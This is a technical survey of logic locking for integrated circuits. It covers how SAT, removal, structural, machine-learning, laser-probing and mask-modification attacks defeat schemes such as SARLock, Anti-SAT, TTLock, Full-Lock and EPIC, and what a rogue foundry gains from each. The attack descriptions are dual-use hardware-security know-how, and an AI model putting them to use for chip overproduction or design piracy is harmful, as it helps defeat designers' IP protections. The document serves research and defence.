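The best query is the one whose output is hardest to predict from the surviving keys. The SAT attack accepts any distinguishing input instead of searching for the best one, so its progress is uneven. In another of Zhong and Guin's examples, with four key bits and an OR gate at the output, one query returned a 1 and removed only two of the 16 keys, because an OR gate outputs 1 for three of its four input combinations. The next query returned a 0, which requires both gate inputs to be 0, and that output was enough to rule out 14 of the 16 keys. Luck of this kind can make a longer key easier to find. On one cone of c432,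 the attack took 138 iterations with 76 key bits and 98 with 77.

Zhong and Guin found that the number of iterations grew roughly linearly as they added XOR and XNOR key gates in each of nine cones. In their abstract, they extend this result to "any locking scheme", which is too broad. The AND structure in c2670 requires exponentially many queries, and they say that locks built on the same principle do too. They observed linear growth for ordinary key gates in ordinary logic, which is how designers had locked circuits until then.

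### Queries and computing time

*Late Breaking Results* (2024) calls the number of distinguishing inputs a preliminary gauge of a lock's security, because some locks can be broken with few queries but the input for each one takes a lot of computation to find. Every query adds two more copies of the circuit to the formula. After 77 queries, the solver has more than 150 copies, although many gates drop out once their inputs are known. When the lock uses look-up tables, each new copy makes the formula much harder to solve.

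Multipliers, which AI chips contain in large numbers, are hard to attack for another reason. On the multiplier c6288, Zhong and Guin found that the number of iterations still grew linearly with key length, but the attack spent most of its time on the last iteration, in which the solver must prove that no distinguishing input is left. An overproducer may not need that proof. He can stop the solver early, take any key that fits the outputs so far, test it on many random inputs and decide whether the chip is good enough to sell.

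A well-designed cipher withstands this kind of attack however many queries the attacker makes. *HOST 2015 paper and code online* explains that designers had not used one because hardware is expensive, and a cipher such as AES would take up a significant part of a chip's area and timing budget just to lock it. They instead scattered a few gates through logic that had another purpose, and nobody had shown that finding the key to such a circuit was hard.

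### From the internal key to a surplus chip

The SAT attack recovers the internal key. How much this helps a foundry with surplus locked chips depends on how each chip receives that key.

| How the chip gets its internal key | What the foundry still needs for each surplus chip |
|---|---|
| Someone enters the internal key directly | Nothing |
| The chip XORs its chip key with its PUF output | A reading of that chip's PUF output |
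| EPIC: the chip decrypts a chip key that the designer has signed | The designer's signature |

Against the simplest locks, the attack needs only a few dozen queries to one chip to unlock every copy. The XOR scheme is almost as easy to break if the foundry can read each chip's PUF output.

In EPIC, knowing the internal key is not enough to unlock another chip. In the previous section's example, the internal key was 13 and the locked chip B had the public key (3, 55). A foundry that has found the 13 with a SAT solver can encrypt it with chip B's public key to get 13³ mod 55 = 52. Chip B would decrypt 52 to 13 and unlock, but it first checks for a signature on 52, which only the designer can make. The foundry could add the signature-checking circuit to its formula and have the solver look for a number that passes, but this amounts to forging an RSA signature, which no known solver can do with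 keys of realistic length.

So under EPIC, the surplus chips stay locked even after the SAT attack fully succeeds. To use the internal key, the foundry has to alter its masks.

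## Locks built to resist the SAT attack, and what became of them

The SAT attack is fast because a typical query rules out many wrong keys. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the attack broke 90 percent of the circuits in the 2015 study with 250 or fewer queries. By the following year, designers had developed locks on which each query rules out almost no wrong keys. These locks stop the SAT attack, but only because a wrong key barely disrupts the circuit, so they offer poor protection against surplus chips.

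### One wrong input for each wrong key

SARLock (2016) adds a comparator to the circuit. If the original circuit computes *f*(*x*) and the correct key is *k*\*, the locked circuit computes

*g* = *f*(*x*) XOR [*x* = *k* and *k* ≠ *k*\*],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A chip with a wrong key therefore errs on a single input, the one that matches its key.

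In the small circuit from the earlier sections, *f* = (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*, let the correct key be 100. A chip with the key 011 outputs 0 instead of 1 on the input 011 and is right on the other seven inputs. If the attacker queries 011, the activated chip returns 1, which rules out the key 011 and no other. Each of the seven wrong keys needs its own query, so the attacker needs seven queries however he chooses the inputs.

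Anti-SAT, from the same year, gets a similar result with two complementary blocks. Let G be a large AND function. The designer splits the key into halves *k*₁ and *k*₂, computes

*s* = G(*x* XOR *k*₁) AND NOT G(*x* XOR *k*₂),

and XORs *s* into a wire of the circuit. If the two halves are equal, *s* is always 0 and the circuit works. If they differ, *s* is 1 for exactly one input. A block with *n* inputs needs 2*n* key bits but only about 2ⁿ queries, so a 128-bit Anti-SAT key resists the attack about as well as a 64-bit SARLock key.

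Engineers call both schemes point-function locks, because a point function outputs 1 for a single input pattern.

### A 64-bit lock in numbers

A 64-bit SARLock key has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ wrong values, and the SAT attack has to rule them out one at a time, so it is no faster than trying every key. That would take 585 years at a billion keys per second, or more than a billion years at two milliseconds per query, the scan-chain speed estimated in the previous section.

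But by the same arithmetic, a surplus chip with any wrong key, fed a billion random inputs per second, makes one mistake every 585 years on average. If a foundry sold 100,000 such chips and all of them ran at that rate, the batch would make one mistake about every two days. Real inputs are not random, so the pattern that triggers a mistake could come up more often, but the foundry can choose a key whose pattern never appears in normal use.

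Signed activation does not fix this weakness. A chip that has never received its key has some value on its key wires, and with a point-function lock nearly any value is good enough. Under EPIC, the foundry could therefore sell surplus chips without activating them, unless some other circuit kept them switched off.

### Output corruption against queries

The conflict between stopping the attack and spoiling the chip is not peculiar to these two schemes. Suppose that every wrong *n*-bit key errs on at least a share ε of all inputs, and that the attacker queries *m* random inputs. A given wrong key agrees with the chip on all of them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Since there are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong keys, the expected number of survivors drops below one once

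*m* > 0.69*n*/ε.

If every wrong 64-bit key corrupts at least 1 percent of inputs, about 4,400 queries are enough for the attacker, and they take nine seconds with the scan chain. If every wrong key corrupts only one input in a million, the attacker needs about 44 million queries, which take roughly a day. To make the attack take centuries, the designer has to accept wrong keys that almost never cause an error.

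This bound counts only queries, not the computing time each one requires. Sweeney, Heule and Pileggi (2020) divide SAT-resistant locks by whether they increase the number of queries or the computing time per query.

### Settling for a nearly correct key

Designers tried to get both properties by combining ordinary key gates, which corrupt the output, with a point-function lock, which was meant to keep the SAT attack from finishing. Attackers responded to these compound locks by stopping the SAT attack early.

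AppSAT runs the normal SAT attack but pauses every few rounds to test its current key on random inputs. If the key gives a wrong output, that input becomes a new constraint. If the error rate is below a limit the attacker sets, the attack stops and returns the key. On a lock with 64 ordinary key bits and 64 SARLock bits, wrong ordinary bits cause frequent errors, so the attack soon corrects them. The SARLock bits it returns are probably wrong, but they cause an error on only one input in 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

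*Threats on Logic Locking* explains that AppSAT builds on "probably approximately correct" learning. By the reasoning in the last subsection, if a 128-bit key agrees with the chip on 100,000 random inputs, the attacker can be 99 percent confident that the key gives a wrong output on fewer than one input in a thousand. Testing those inputs on the chip takes a little over three minutes.

Two other attacks separate the parts of a compound lock more explicitly. Double-DIP accepts only inputs that rule out at least two wrong keys. When no such inputs are left, the ordinary key bits are correct and only the point function remains. The bit-flipping attack changes one key bit at a time and counts the inputs on which the output changes, which are many for an ordinary key bit and hardly any for a SARLock bit.

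An attacker who wants a perfect circuit can also use the bypass attack. He picks two wrong keys, uses a solver to find the inputs for which they produce different outputs, and gets the correct outputs from an activated chip. He then adds a circuit that recognises those inputs and corrects the output. This patch is small for a point-function lock, but it grows quickly as output corruption increases. An overproducer would have to change his masks to add the patch, and has little reason to do so for an error that no buyer will see.

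### Cutting the lock out

SARLock leaves the original circuit intact beside the comparator, so a thief who can find the comparator in the netlist can delete it. Anti-SAT is harder to spot, but the outputs of its two blocks have unusually large, opposite skews. The skew of a wire is the probability that it carries a 1 on a random input, minus 0.5. A three-input AND block outputs 1 for one pattern in eight, which gives a skew of −0.375, and its complement has a skew of +0.375. With 64 inputs the two skews are almost exactly −0.5 and +0.5, the lowest and highest values possible.

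In Anti-SAT, these two signals feed the same gate. The signal-probability-skew attack computes the difference in skew between the inputs of every gate in the netlist and picks the gate with the largest difference. It then replaces that gate's output with the constant that a correct key would produce and deletes the logic that fed the gate. *Threats on Logic Locking* presents the algorithm as needing only the locked netlist.

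When designers mixed Anti-SAT with ordinary key gates, attackers first ran AppSAT to find the key bits for the ordinary gates. They then looked for the gate where most of the remaining key wires converged, with about half leading to each input.

Removing the lock produces a clean copy of the design, which is what a design thief wants. It does not unlock chips printed from the original masks, which still contain the lock. But if the lock is SARLock or Anti-SAT, the overproducer can ignore it.

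### Taking a piece out of the circuit

TTLock answers the removal attack by damaging the original circuit. The designer picks a secret input pattern *p* and changes the circuit so that it gives the wrong output on *p*. A separate restore unit compares each input with the key and flips the output when they match. Together they compute

*g* = *f*(*x*) XOR [*x* = *p*] XOR [*x* = *k*].

Let *p* be 110 in the small circuit. The altered circuit outputs 0 for that input, where the original outputs 1, and the key 110 makes the restore unit flip it back. With the key 010, the chip gives the wrong output for both 110 and 010. A thief who deletes the restore unit gets a circuit that is wrong on 110, but does not know which input is affected. The SAT attack rules out one key per query until it tries *p*, which takes about half of the 2ⁿ possible inputs on average.

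TTLock is the simplest member of a family called stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL). The more general SFLL-HD can strip more than one pattern. It flips the output for every input that differs from the secret pattern in exactly *h* positions, which is a Hamming distance of *h*. The restore unit flips the output again for every input at distance *h* from the key. TTLock is the case *h* = 0.

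The designer can adjust *h* to trade the number of queries an attack needs against the corruption a wrong key causes. These figures are for a 64-bit key. The attacker needs few further queries after finding a stripped pattern, so the last column roughly gives the length of the attack.

| *h* | Patterns stripped | Average time between errors with a typical wrong key, at a billion random inputs per second | Queries to hit a stripped pattern |
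|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 292 years | about 10¹⁹ |
| 2 | 2,016 | 53 days | about 10¹⁶ |
| 8 | 4.4 billion | 2 seconds | about 4 billion |
| 16 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 19 microseconds | about 38,000 |

At *h* = 8, a chip with a wrong key would be unreliable in heavy use, and the queries, at two milliseconds each, would take about three months. That is a better compromise than SARLock offers, but a determined foundry could wait three months.

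The 2017 paper that introduced SFLL had "Provably-Secure Logic Locking" in its title. Its proof concerned the function *g*, in particular how many queries an attacker needs and what he gains by deleting the restore unit. The proof did not cover the gates that design software produces when it builds the altered circuit, and most later attacks exploited those gates. It also did not show that a wrong key would make a chip unsaleable.

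### Reading the secret pattern from the gates

The simplest way to strip a pattern from a circuit is to add logic that recognises it. This puts the secret pattern in the netlist, and the designer relies on ordinary design software, which is not built to hide anything, to blend it into the surrounding logic.

The FALL attack, short for functional analysis attacks on logic locking, looks for this recogniser. For example, if a wire carries *a* AND *b* AND NOT *c*, changing *a* or *b* from 0 to 1 can turn it on but never off, and changing *c* from 0 to 1 can only turn it off. A wire is a candidate if each input can change it in only one direction, and those directions give the secret pattern, here 110. For larger values of *h*, the attack also uses properties of Hamming distance. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, note that FALL can often recover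 the locking information without an activated chip. A foundry could therefore attack a design before the first legitimate chip goes on sale. Chakraborty and colleagues add that FALL works only if the design software has left the recogniser intact.

A later variant, SFLL-fault, removes logic from the circuit instead of adding a recogniser, which leaves no recogniser for FALL to find. With a *k*-bit key, the missing logic could be any of 2 to the power 2ᵏ functions. But Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the method protects only a few input patterns, which leaves it open to approximate attacks. SFLL-fault therefore makes it harder to steal the design, but an overproducer can again use nearly any key.

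KRATT (2024) attacks both point-function and stripped-functionality locks. It traces the protected inputs from the key wires and isolates the signal that switches the errors on and off. It then checks whether some key keeps this signal constant for every input, a condition that an ordinary SAT formula cannot express compactly. If that is not enough, it searches the altered circuit for traces of the secret pattern. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* gives running times for four test circuits with 128 key bits, on a server with 32 processing units.

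| Circuit | SAT attack on XOR/XNOR key gates | KRATT on Anti-SAT | KRATT on TTLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| b20 | 19 s | 23 s | 147 s |
| b22 | 47 s | 39 s | 219 s |
| b17 | 63 s | 59 s | 398 s |
| b19 | 3,270 s | 414 s | 21,845 s |

Anti-SAT did no better than the ordinary key gates it was meant to improve on, and on the largest circuit it fell about eight times faster. TTLock took the longest to break, but six hours is a short delay for a company with a production line. KRATT's lead author also led this comparison, and Muhammad Yasin, who co-invented TTLock, helped develop KRATT, so the figures are not independent. They agree with the results of the earlier attacks, though, and Yasin had no obvious motive to exaggerate TTLock's weakness.

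Machine learning automates the search for traces. A netlist is a graph of gates and wires, so an attacker can lock many circuits and train a neural network on them to identify the locking gates in an unfamiliar design. GNNUnlock (2021) uses graph neural networks this way to attack supposedly provably secure locks, and it needs no activated chip. In Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison, SAIL, the neural-network attack described earlier, breaks randomly placed key gates but not the point-function locks or SFLL.

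### Making each query slow

Full-Lock (2019) is meant to make the attack's SAT problems take too long to solve. The designer picks a set of gates, sends their input wires through a scrambling network, and replaces the gates with look-up tables whose contents are part of the key. The network consists of small switch boxes, each of which passes two wires straight through or swaps them, and can invert either one. A network for 32 wires has eight rows of 16 boxes. At three key bits per box, the network uses 384 bits, and 16 two-input tables add 64 more.

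A wrong setting in Full-Lock corrupts the output heavily, so the lock avoids SARLock's weakness. An attacker also gains nothing by removing the lock, because the original gates are no longer there. The Full-Lock paper reports that the SAT attack ran for 15 days on circuits with 32 scrambled wires without finding the correct setting.

Sweeney and colleagues broke most such circuits in seconds by rewriting the formula. The network's 384 bits can only rearrange its wires and sometimes invert them, so they replaced the switch boxes in the formula with one variable for each possible connection, which is true if input *i* goes to output *o*, and a rule that each output has exactly one input. For 32 wires this takes 1,024 variables, more than before, but the solver can now make a connection by setting one variable. Previously, it had to set a whole path of switches to determine where a wire went.

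The simplified network allows some arrangements that the real one cannot produce, but it also allows the correct one, and the attacker uses the activated chip to rule out the rest. He then looks for switch settings that produce that arrangement.

The researchers also removed duplicate solutions. If the network can swap the two inputs of a look-up table, some tables are equivalent to others with the inputs reversed, and the solver searches both unnecessarily. Fixing the order of the inputs leaves 12 of the 16 possible two-input tables to search. For tables with five inputs, this step alone made the attack about ten times faster.

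The attack failed to break most circuits with 64 scrambled wires within the four-hour limit. Some of the improvement may also have come from a newer solver, which broke a few of the 32-wire circuits even with the original formula. Still, the 15-day figure reflected one solver's performance on one formula and was weak evidence of how hard the lock was to break.

Sweeney and colleagues proposed a stronger version that moves gates of the original circuit into the switch boxes, so the network does more than rearrange wires. On every test circuit, a network of 16 wires was enough to make the attack run out of time. They did not measure the added area or delay, or how often a chip would produce errors with the best key found within the time limit. They also warned that an attacker might break such small networks by simple enumeration.

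### Borrowing strength from a cipher

Some designers have put a cipher on the chip despite the overhead. In a 2016 scheme, the chip uses the activation key to encrypt a fixed pattern with AES, and the 128 output bits control ordinary XOR and XNOR key gates. A wrong key gives output bits unrelated to the correct ones, which corrupts the circuit heavily. An attacker would have to break AES to find the right key.

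*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* shows how an attacker can still steal the design. Because the fixed pattern and the correct key never change, the 128 bits that reach the key gates are also constant. The attacker finds where logic that depends only on the key meets the rest of the circuit, cuts the wires there and treats them as 128 ordinary key inputs. The SAT attack then recovers their values, which took between 3.4 and 11.4 hours on the four test circuits.

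The attacker now has the original design but not the AES key. The researchers tried for three days to compute the key from the recovered bits, without success. They conclude that the 2016 scheme "can prevent overproduction, but not piracy". However, it prevents overproduction only while the foundry prints from its original masks. If the foundry can connect those 128 wires to fixed values, it no longer needs the key.

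AES made b20, a test circuit, 24 times larger, and a different scheme based on the cipher Trivium made it 123 times larger. These ratios mostly reflect how small the test circuits are. An AES block with all its rounds laid out side by side took up 0.24 square millimetres in an old 65-nanometre process, while a large processor covers several hundred, so the block adds little to the area of a big chip. Chakraborty and colleagues cite an overhead of 10 to 20 times for another lock based on one-way functions, and the same caution applies to that figure.

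The same 2026 paper proposes SOHNI, which feeds the output of a small cipher into TTLock and hides the connection between them with look-up tables. With the smallest cipher, SOHNI added 106 percent to the area of b20 but only 1.6 percent to that of b19. None of the attacks its designers tried found a key or the original circuit within three days.

SOHNI is presented as a defence against both overproduction and piracy, but its protection against overproduction is doubtful because it inherits TTLock's low output corruption. With the smallest cipher, the altered circuit is wrong for only one of the roughly 4.3 billion patterns of 32 input bits. A foundry could probably fill the look-up tables so that the restore unit never acts, then sell chips with only that fault. Ordinary key gates driven by an AES key corrupt a surplus chip's outputs far more.

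### Schemes from 2025 and 2026

SCONE, a 2025 relative of SFLL, gives a circuit with *n* inputs *m* more, each an XOR of some of the original ones. The extra inputs contain no new information, so an attacker still faces only 2ⁿ input patterns, not the 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ claimed for the scheme. For example, if *e*₁ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *e*₂ = *x*₂ XOR *x*₃, the five wires could carry 32 patterns, but only eight occur because *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ determine the other two.

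In one version of SCONE, the circuit that computes the extra inputs is on the chip, and Saha and colleagues worked out its rules from the netlist. For instance, setting *x*₁ to 1 and the other inputs to 0 shows which of the extra inputs depend on *x*₁. In general, *n* independent trials determine every rule. The attack recovered all the rules in every circuit tested, including an ARM Cortex-M0 processor with 400 extra inputs. It took under four minutes on the processor and about six hours on the largest test circuit.

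This undermines the argument for SCONE, though the researchers do not claim to recover its key. They suggest adding AND operations to the XOR rules. This blocked their attack and the others they tried, but they concede that it is not a complete proof.

STREAMLOCK changes the lock while the chip runs. A small cipher turns a 128-bit key into a stream of pseudo-random bits, which alter the circuit's outputs differently on every clock cycle. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*, written by STREAMLOCK's designers, reports a flaw in their first version. The original circuit was still present ahead of the final XOR gates, so reading the wires there gave correct outputs in every test.

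They then moved the XOR gates inside the circuit. An attacker who knows where the gates are can still correct for them one after another and recover the full function. The new version also leaked the key. On circuit C3540, the gates exposed 22 bits of the stream per cycle, and a solver recovered the whole key from eight cycles in 1.3 seconds.

The latest version uses at most seven different bits per cycle. The solver then returned wrong keys for up to ten cycles and timed out at 12. This is weak evidence of security, because the time limit was 60 seconds and the three test circuits were small. Twelve cycles at seven bits each give 84 bits, too few to determine a 128-bit key. The attacker would need at least 19 cycles, and nobody has reported how long a solver with a longer time limit would take on that many.

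In *TLGLock*, Sahruri and Margala (2025) build the key into threshold gates. Such a gate multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. The key bits are extra inputs with their own weights. The solver failed to break several circuits within an hour, and Sahruri and Margala claim three times the SAT resistance of TTLock.

The keys had only 5 to 18 bits, however. The solver timed out on the circuit b15 with a five-bit key, but an attacker can try all 32 keys against an activated chip's inputs and outputs. The timeout shows that the solver handles these gates badly, but it is not useful evidence about the lock. The paper's small worked example is also wrong. It starts from a gate that outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ reaches 3, and adds the key terms −2*k*₁ + 3*k*₂ to the sum. The stated correct key, (1,1), adds 1, so two inputs are enough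 to turn the gate on. Only the key (0,0) preserves the original function.

### Who has tested the claims

Other research groups have tested SARLock, Anti-SAT, SFLL-HD and Full-Lock thoroughly and found practical attacks on all four. The AES scheme and SCONE have each had at least one outside analysis that refuted a central claim without recovering the key. The results above for SOHNI, the capped version of STREAMLOCK, TLGLock and the strengthened Full-Lock all come from the designers, and cover only the attacks they chose to run, for as long as they ran them.

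Locks are hard for outsiders to test, partly because designers rarely publish their code. In *LockForge*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2025) found public code for only a small share of recent locking schemes, mostly under 10 percent. Without the code, an attacker first has to rebuild the lock from a paper that may leave out important settings.

LockForge uses language models to rebuild locking schemes from their papers. One model reads the paper, lists its main ideas and writes a program that locks circuits as described. The system runs the program on test circuits and checks that the correct key restores the original function. Two other models, which have not seen the paper, then score the code against a checklist and answer true-or-false questions about it. The researchers tested LockForge on ten schemes, including SFLL-HD and HARPOON. All ten ran correctly when ChatGPT-5 wrote the programs,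 compared with two for DeepSeek-V3 and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Public code existed for four of the ten schemes, and the rebuilt versions scored about as well as the originals. For the other six, the only evidence that the code matches the scheme is the models' own judgement and the test runs. The project did not attack any of the rebuilt locks, so it provides no evidence yet about their security. It has made such attacks easier, and the analysis of SCONE cites it as a source for its locked test circuits. However, an attack on a rebuilt lock may exploit a mistake in the copy, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does without the designers' own code.

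## What a foundry can do with probes and altered masks

The attacks described so far need little more than a netlist, a computer and, in many cases, an activated chip. A foundry can also probe chips and alter the masks used to make them. Engels and colleagues point out that locking researchers name the foundry as their main adversary, yet usually assume an attacker who never opens a chip or interferes with manufacture. A few papers mention physical attacks, but dismiss them as unrealistic or claim to protect against them without a detailed argument.

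### An attacker who owns the factory

In the revised model, the attacker has the locked netlist, several locked chips, several activated ones, a laboratory for analysing chips and access to the masks. A foundry needs such a laboratory anyway to find out why chips fail. The designer of a lock may assume a weaker attacker, such as a company that handles chips only after testing, but should then state the limits of the protection.

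Engels and colleagues also define what counts as success. The attacker can have three goals:

1. Unlock ordinary locked chips, printed from the designer's unaltered masks.
2. Disable or weaken the lock during fabrication, so that the foundry can unlock the chips it prints afterwards.
3. Remove the lock from the netlist, which gives the attacker a clean copy of the design.

The first goal suits an overproducer best, because the existing masks can then produce chips ready to sell. The second adds the cost of a mask change, and an overproducer who reaches only the third must pay for new masks. In the opening section's invented figures, a mask set cost $10 million and 100,000 surplus chips brought in $2 million more than they cost to make. That foundry would lose money if it reached only the third goal, but could still make a profit if it reached the second.

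Engels and colleagues' evaluation under this model is theoretical. They reason from what laboratories and mask-repair tools can already do, and did not probe a locked chip or manufacture one from altered masks.

### Why the internal key is exposed

A locked chip holds its internal key in flip-flops for as long as it is running, however well the permanent memory hides the key, because the key gates produce wrong outputs as soon as the key disappears. A chip that encrypts data, by contrast, can read its key from protected memory when needed and clear the working copy soon afterwards. In principle, the designer of a locked chip could leave out the flip-flops and connect the memory directly to the key gates. But Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019) note in *Defense-in-depth* that the chip would still need circuitry to read the key from memory, and an attacker could target that circuitry instead.

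Failure-analysis engineers can read a signal inside a working chip by touching a wire with a fine needle, or without contact by using a laser or an electron beam. A locking key is easier to read than a rapidly changing signal because it stays constant while the chip is on. The attacker can take as long as necessary and does not need to control the chip's clock. A foundry also has the chip's layout, which helps it find where to probe.

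As with the SAT attack, a foundry that learns the internal key can unlock every copy under the simplest locks, but under EPIC it learns only the design. CLIP gives every chip its own internal key, based on manufacturing variation, so reading one chip's key does not help with the next. However, even the designer has to test each CLIP chip to discover its key, and CLIP's inventors acknowledge that an attacker could do the same.

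Resistance to the SAT attack does not protect a lock against probing. In the AES-based lock from the previous section, for instance, the 128 bits that reach the key gates are constant, and a probe could read them without breaking the cipher.

An attacker may also learn part of a key by measuring the chip's power consumption, without opening the chip. Engels and colleagues cite experiments in which this method recovered more than half of a 32-bit key when the key gates were placed randomly. It worked less well when the designer had placed the gates more carefully.

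### Reading stored bits with a laser

Infrared light passes through silicon, so engineers can examine transistors from the back of a chip, away from the metal wiring on the front. One common form of laser probing detects only transistors that are switching, so it would miss a constant key. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) describes laser logic state imaging as a way to read static signals, which it does by slightly varying the chip's supply voltage. Thermal laser stimulation heats one spot at a time and records tiny changes in the chip's power consumption that depend on the stored bits.

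In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues tested whether these methods work for an attacker who does not have the layout. They loaded random keys into a chip, took an image for each key and trained neural networks to predict the key bits from the images. The table gives the results for three devices, with process sizes in nanometres (nm). Smaller sizes generally mean newer and denser chips.

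| Device | Process | What held the key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xilinx Kintex UltraScale FPGA | 20 nm | Battery-backed memory with a 256-bit key | 100 images were enough to locate every key bit; most networks trained on single bits made no errors |
| Texas Instruments MSP430 microcontroller | 180 nm | 512 key bits in a 1,024-byte memory | 300 images were enough to locate every key bit with the rest of the memory set to zero; about 800 with random data there |
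| Intel Cyclone IV FPGA | 60 nm | Blocks of 16 registers | At most 150 images were enough to predict the tested bits without error |

These results fall short of a complete attack. The researchers measured accuracy on held-back images from the same experiments and did not read an unknown key from a separate chip, although they expected chips to differ little. Their method also needs a training chip whose key the attacker can change, which rules out keys stored permanently in fuses. A foundry with the layout could avoid much of this training, because the networks were meant to replace knowledge of the chip's design.

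The experiments were cheap. Krachenfels and colleagues estimate that renting a suitable microscope with an operator costs about $300 an hour. At that rate, imaging would cost between $509 for the 20 nm chip and $52,000 for the microcontroller with random data in its memory. The $509 assumes only 50 images, and the 100 they used to locate the whole key would cost about $1,000. Buying the equipment for both methods costs around $1 million. A foundry that already owns it and needs to read only one shared key would spend little compared with the $2 million at stake in the earlier example.

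None of the three devices contained a logic lock. In the closest published test, researchers showed that laser probing could extract the values of a locking key from a 28 nm FPGA. Tan, Karri and colleagues (2020) describe the test in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, and *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) lists logic locking among the protections that optical probing has broken.

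### Smaller transistors

Tan and colleagues doubt that the 28 nm result carries over to the newest chips. The smallest distance that an optical microscope can resolve is roughly

*R* = 0.61*λ*/NA,

where *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a wavelength of 1,064 nm and an NA of about 3, *R* is about 216 nm. On processes of 7 nm and below, a spot of that size often covers a cluster of gates, and their signals become very hard or impossible to separate. The designer can make this worse for the attacker by packing the key gates tightly or by choosing heavily doped silicon, which absorbs infrared light.

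Several of these researchers had invented locking schemes and had an interest in defending them, but the resolution limit is real, and Krachenfels and colleagues also acknowledge it. They reply that memory cells do not always shrink with the rest of the chip. The key cells on their 20 nm device measured 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, larger than the cells on the 180 nm microcontroller. An attacker also needs only a visible difference between a stored 0 and a stored 1, not a sharp picture of each transistor. However, they had not tested this on cells smaller than the laser spot. Tan and colleagues themselves mention a successful reading of 14 nm memory. A laser attack on an advanced chip is therefore more likely to succeed against a large key memory than against small flip-flops or the key gates.

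### Power wiring on the back

Some new designs move the power wires to the back of the chip, which puts metal where the laser used to enter. The trade publication Electronics360 says this removes the access that failure analysis traditionally relies on. The conference abstract *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* likewise predicts that laser probing and the detection of light from transistors will stop working.

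Electron beams are the main alternative, but the sources disagree on how easily they reach the transistors. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells the equipment, states that the beam can pass through metal wiring from either side. According to the conference abstract, the beam needs a direct line of sight, so engineers must first cut access holes with a focused ion beam (FIB), a tool that removes or deposits material at very small scales. Most high-performance chips have more than ten metal layers on the front, which leaves few places to cut. The abstract is probably the better guide to how hard the work is, because it is more cautious and is not a sales document.

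Chip makers face the same obstacle when they look for faults in their own products. Joshi, Abtahi and colleagues at Intel describe backside power as a new challenge for debugging with probes. EDFA (2026), a magazine for failure-analysis engineers, reports that one type of infrared detector gives better images of such chips but costs more and is more complex. If a foundry learns to inspect the signals in its own chips, it can use the same method to read a locking key. Backside power is therefore likely to keep out an attacker with a rented laser microscope for longer than it keeps out the foundry.

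### Shields and sensors

A designer can cover sensitive wires with a shield, a mesh of other wires that detects cuts. Rahman and colleagues explain that an attacker with an advanced FIB may be able to reach between the mesh wires or build a detour around a cut, and that most chips have little or no protection on the back. A tamper sensor can erase the key memory, but traces of the data sometimes last long enough for an attacker to read them. Because each defence has gaps, Rahman and colleagues recommend combining several independent layers to make every route to the key expensive.

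An opaque coating on the back of the chip would block lasers, and the chip could monitor the coating for damage. In 2021 Krachenfels and colleagues knew of no such coating that was ready for mass production. They also tried splitting each key bit into two stored bits whose XOR is the original bit. On the 20 nm FPGA's memory, their networks still predicted every combination they tested. On the microcontroller, the networks predicted only some combinations.

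According to Tan and colleagues, logic locking protects the design during manufacture, and tamper protection takes over once the chip is in use. But a foundry can buy a chip that is in use and apply what it learns to its surplus chips, so a design locked with a shared internal key needs both.

A foundry also manufactures the shield and sensor along with the chip they protect. If the designer activates chips remotely, the foundry could make a few without the protection, have the designer activate one and probe it. The designer can make this harder by activating chips in-house and adding some of the protection there, because the foundry would then have to get a finished chip from somewhere else.

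### Making every chip the same

Schemes that give each chip its own chip key rely on a PUF or a random number generator. The foundry can defeat them by altering the masks to replace the random bits with constants. In the opening section's XOR example, a chip whose PUF output was 0110 needed the chip key 1101. If altered masks fix the output at 0110 in every chip, 1101 unlocks them all. The foundry does not need to learn the internal key, and the lock still works as designed.

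Engels and colleagues apply this argument to CLIP, the XOR scheme and EPIC. The argument also covers the state-machine locks of Alkabani and Koushanfar, because chips with identical PUF outputs would start in the same state and accept the same input sequence. The foundry has to change only the connection to the lock, because other parts of the chip may also use the random bits. If a self-test uses them, for example, giving it constants instead could make the chip fail.

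The effect on EPIC depends on where activation happens. When the foundry activates chips remotely, altered masks can make every chip generate the same RSA key pair, so the designer's reply for one chip works in all of them. With in-house activation, the designer enters the chip keys and the foundry never receives them. The foundry then has to combine the attacks by reading the internal key from an activated chip and altering the masks to build that key in or disable the signature check.

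| Attack on EPIC | Remote activation | In-house activation |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Goal 3: a clean netlist | Goal 3: a clean netlist |
| Mask modification | Goal 2: chips from altered masks can be unlocked | None |
| Both together | Goals 2 and 3 | Goals 2 and 3 |

The table supports Plaza and Markov's advice to keep activation out of the factory, since a foundry that cannot activate chips needs two successful attacks instead of one. But each attack has to succeed only once, and the foundry can then unlock more chips at almost no extra cost.

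### How hard it is to alter a mask

EPIC's inventors regarded an attack on the masks as unrealistic, and Koushanfar's later proof for state-machine locks assumed that a significant change would cost as much as a new design. Plaza and Markov argue more fully that even an attacker who knows the internal key needs advanced expertise and suitable equipment to enter it by altering a mask, and that each new generation of chips is harder to inspect and modify. They add that a lock need not stop an attacker with unlimited resources, since hardly any defence is effective against someone who can reverse-engineer, copy and alter any chip. They think designers should deal with simpler attacks first.

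Engels and colleagues answer that small mask changes are routine. Masks often come out with defects, and manufacturers repair them because a new mask costs much more. A 2006 study they cite found that repair was neither expensive nor slow compared with the rest of mask production. In 2012 Zeiss, which makes repair equipment, said its tools could work on features smaller than 20 nm. The proposed attack would only disconnect a few wires and tie them to a constant 0 or 1, without adding any gates.

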